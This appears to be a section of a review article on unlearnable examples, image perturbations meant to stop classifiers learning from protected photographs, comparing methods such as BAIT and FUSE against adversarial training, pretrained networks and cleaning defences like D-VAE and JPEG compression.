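Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked versions of its training images, gives the trainer another guarantee. Suppose a network labels an altered photograph of a cat correctly, and no perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel value changes that label. The original photograph is within that range, so the network labels it correctly too. The error on clean images is therefore at most the robust error on altered images, if the perturbation budget is at least as large as the owner's changes. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) credits this bound to Tao and colleagues (2021). Unlike the bound of Kumar and colleagues, it can be useful at 8/255, but only if the robust error on the altered images is low, which is difficult to achieve at that budget even with clean data.

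In practice, adversarial training recovered about 79% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images of Huang and colleagues. In response, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) proposed changes that minimize the loss under adversarial training instead of ordinary training. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, this method and a later one fail once the trainer's budget reaches half the owner's.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) instead bases its method on the lowest error that any classifier can achieve. Adversarial training on the altered data still gave an accuracy of 74.5%, 21.5 percentage points below training on the original data. A model with that accuracy has clearly learned from the data, although the paper calls such a model largely unusable.

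### Pretrained networks and image cleaning

Developers now usually build an image classifier from a network pretrained on a large collection of other images, rather than training one from scratch. Such a network already responds to shapes and textures, so it depends less on a false cue. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of protection against pretrained networks. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on altered ones. With clean training data, the pretrained networks reached 84.1% (ResNet-18) and 86.5% (the larger ResNet-50).

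| Protection | ResNet-18 from scratch | Pretrained ResNet-18 | Pretrained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 16.4% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15.2% | 74.5% | 85.1% |
| Transferable (TUE) | 10.7% | 82.7% | 85.7% |
| Game-based (GUE) | 13.3% | 23.2% | 71.4% |
| BAIT | 10.2% | 14.4% | 14.8% |

Pretraining almost completely undid some of the protections. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, were even more resistant to them, and one kept an accuracy above 90% on TUE data.

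Li and colleagues' method, BAIT, is the exception. It optimizes each pattern so that a pretrained network gives the pattern's label even when the picture shows something else, such as "dog" for a cat with the dog pattern. The pattern then overrides what the network learned in pretraining. Accuracy also stayed low when the network had been pretrained on images the owner had not planned for, at 20.6% after pretraining on CIFAR-100. But very heavy JPEG compression of the training images raised accuracy from 14.4% to 68.1%, compared with 74.0% for clean images compressed in the same way. A trainer willing to lose some image quality can therefore recover most of the accuracy that the protection removes.

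Other defences try to remove the changes before training. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) tests three of them on CIFAR-10. D-VAE, which reconstructs the images, was the most effective against the error-minimizing changes. It raised accuracy to 91.4%, compared with 93.3% for clean images treated the same way. The paper's method, FUSE, spreads its changes over coarse and fine image detail, so filtering out either does not remove them. Accuracy on FUSE data was 12.2% after D-VAE and at most 25.1% after the other two defences. It also stayed low under adversarial training. This does not contradict the bound above, which guarantees clean accuracy only when the trainer's budget is large enough and the robust error on altered images is low.

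### What an owner can be promised

Based on experiments, an owner can expect altered data to be nearly useless to someone who trains an ordinary network from scratch only on that data. The existing certificate does not guarantee this for the networks that people actually train. BAIT and FUSE extend the finding to some pretrained networks and cleaning methods, but only to those that researchers have tried.

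The trainer has the advantage of time, because they can keep a copied photograph until a better defence against its alterations appears, and the owner can no longer change that copy. The error-minimizing changes of 2021 were effective against the networks they were designed for, but anyone who kept those images can now recover nearly all their training value with D-VAE. Larger changes would be harder to undo and would fall outside the bound of Kumar and colleagues, but they would also spoil the pictures for the people meant to see them.
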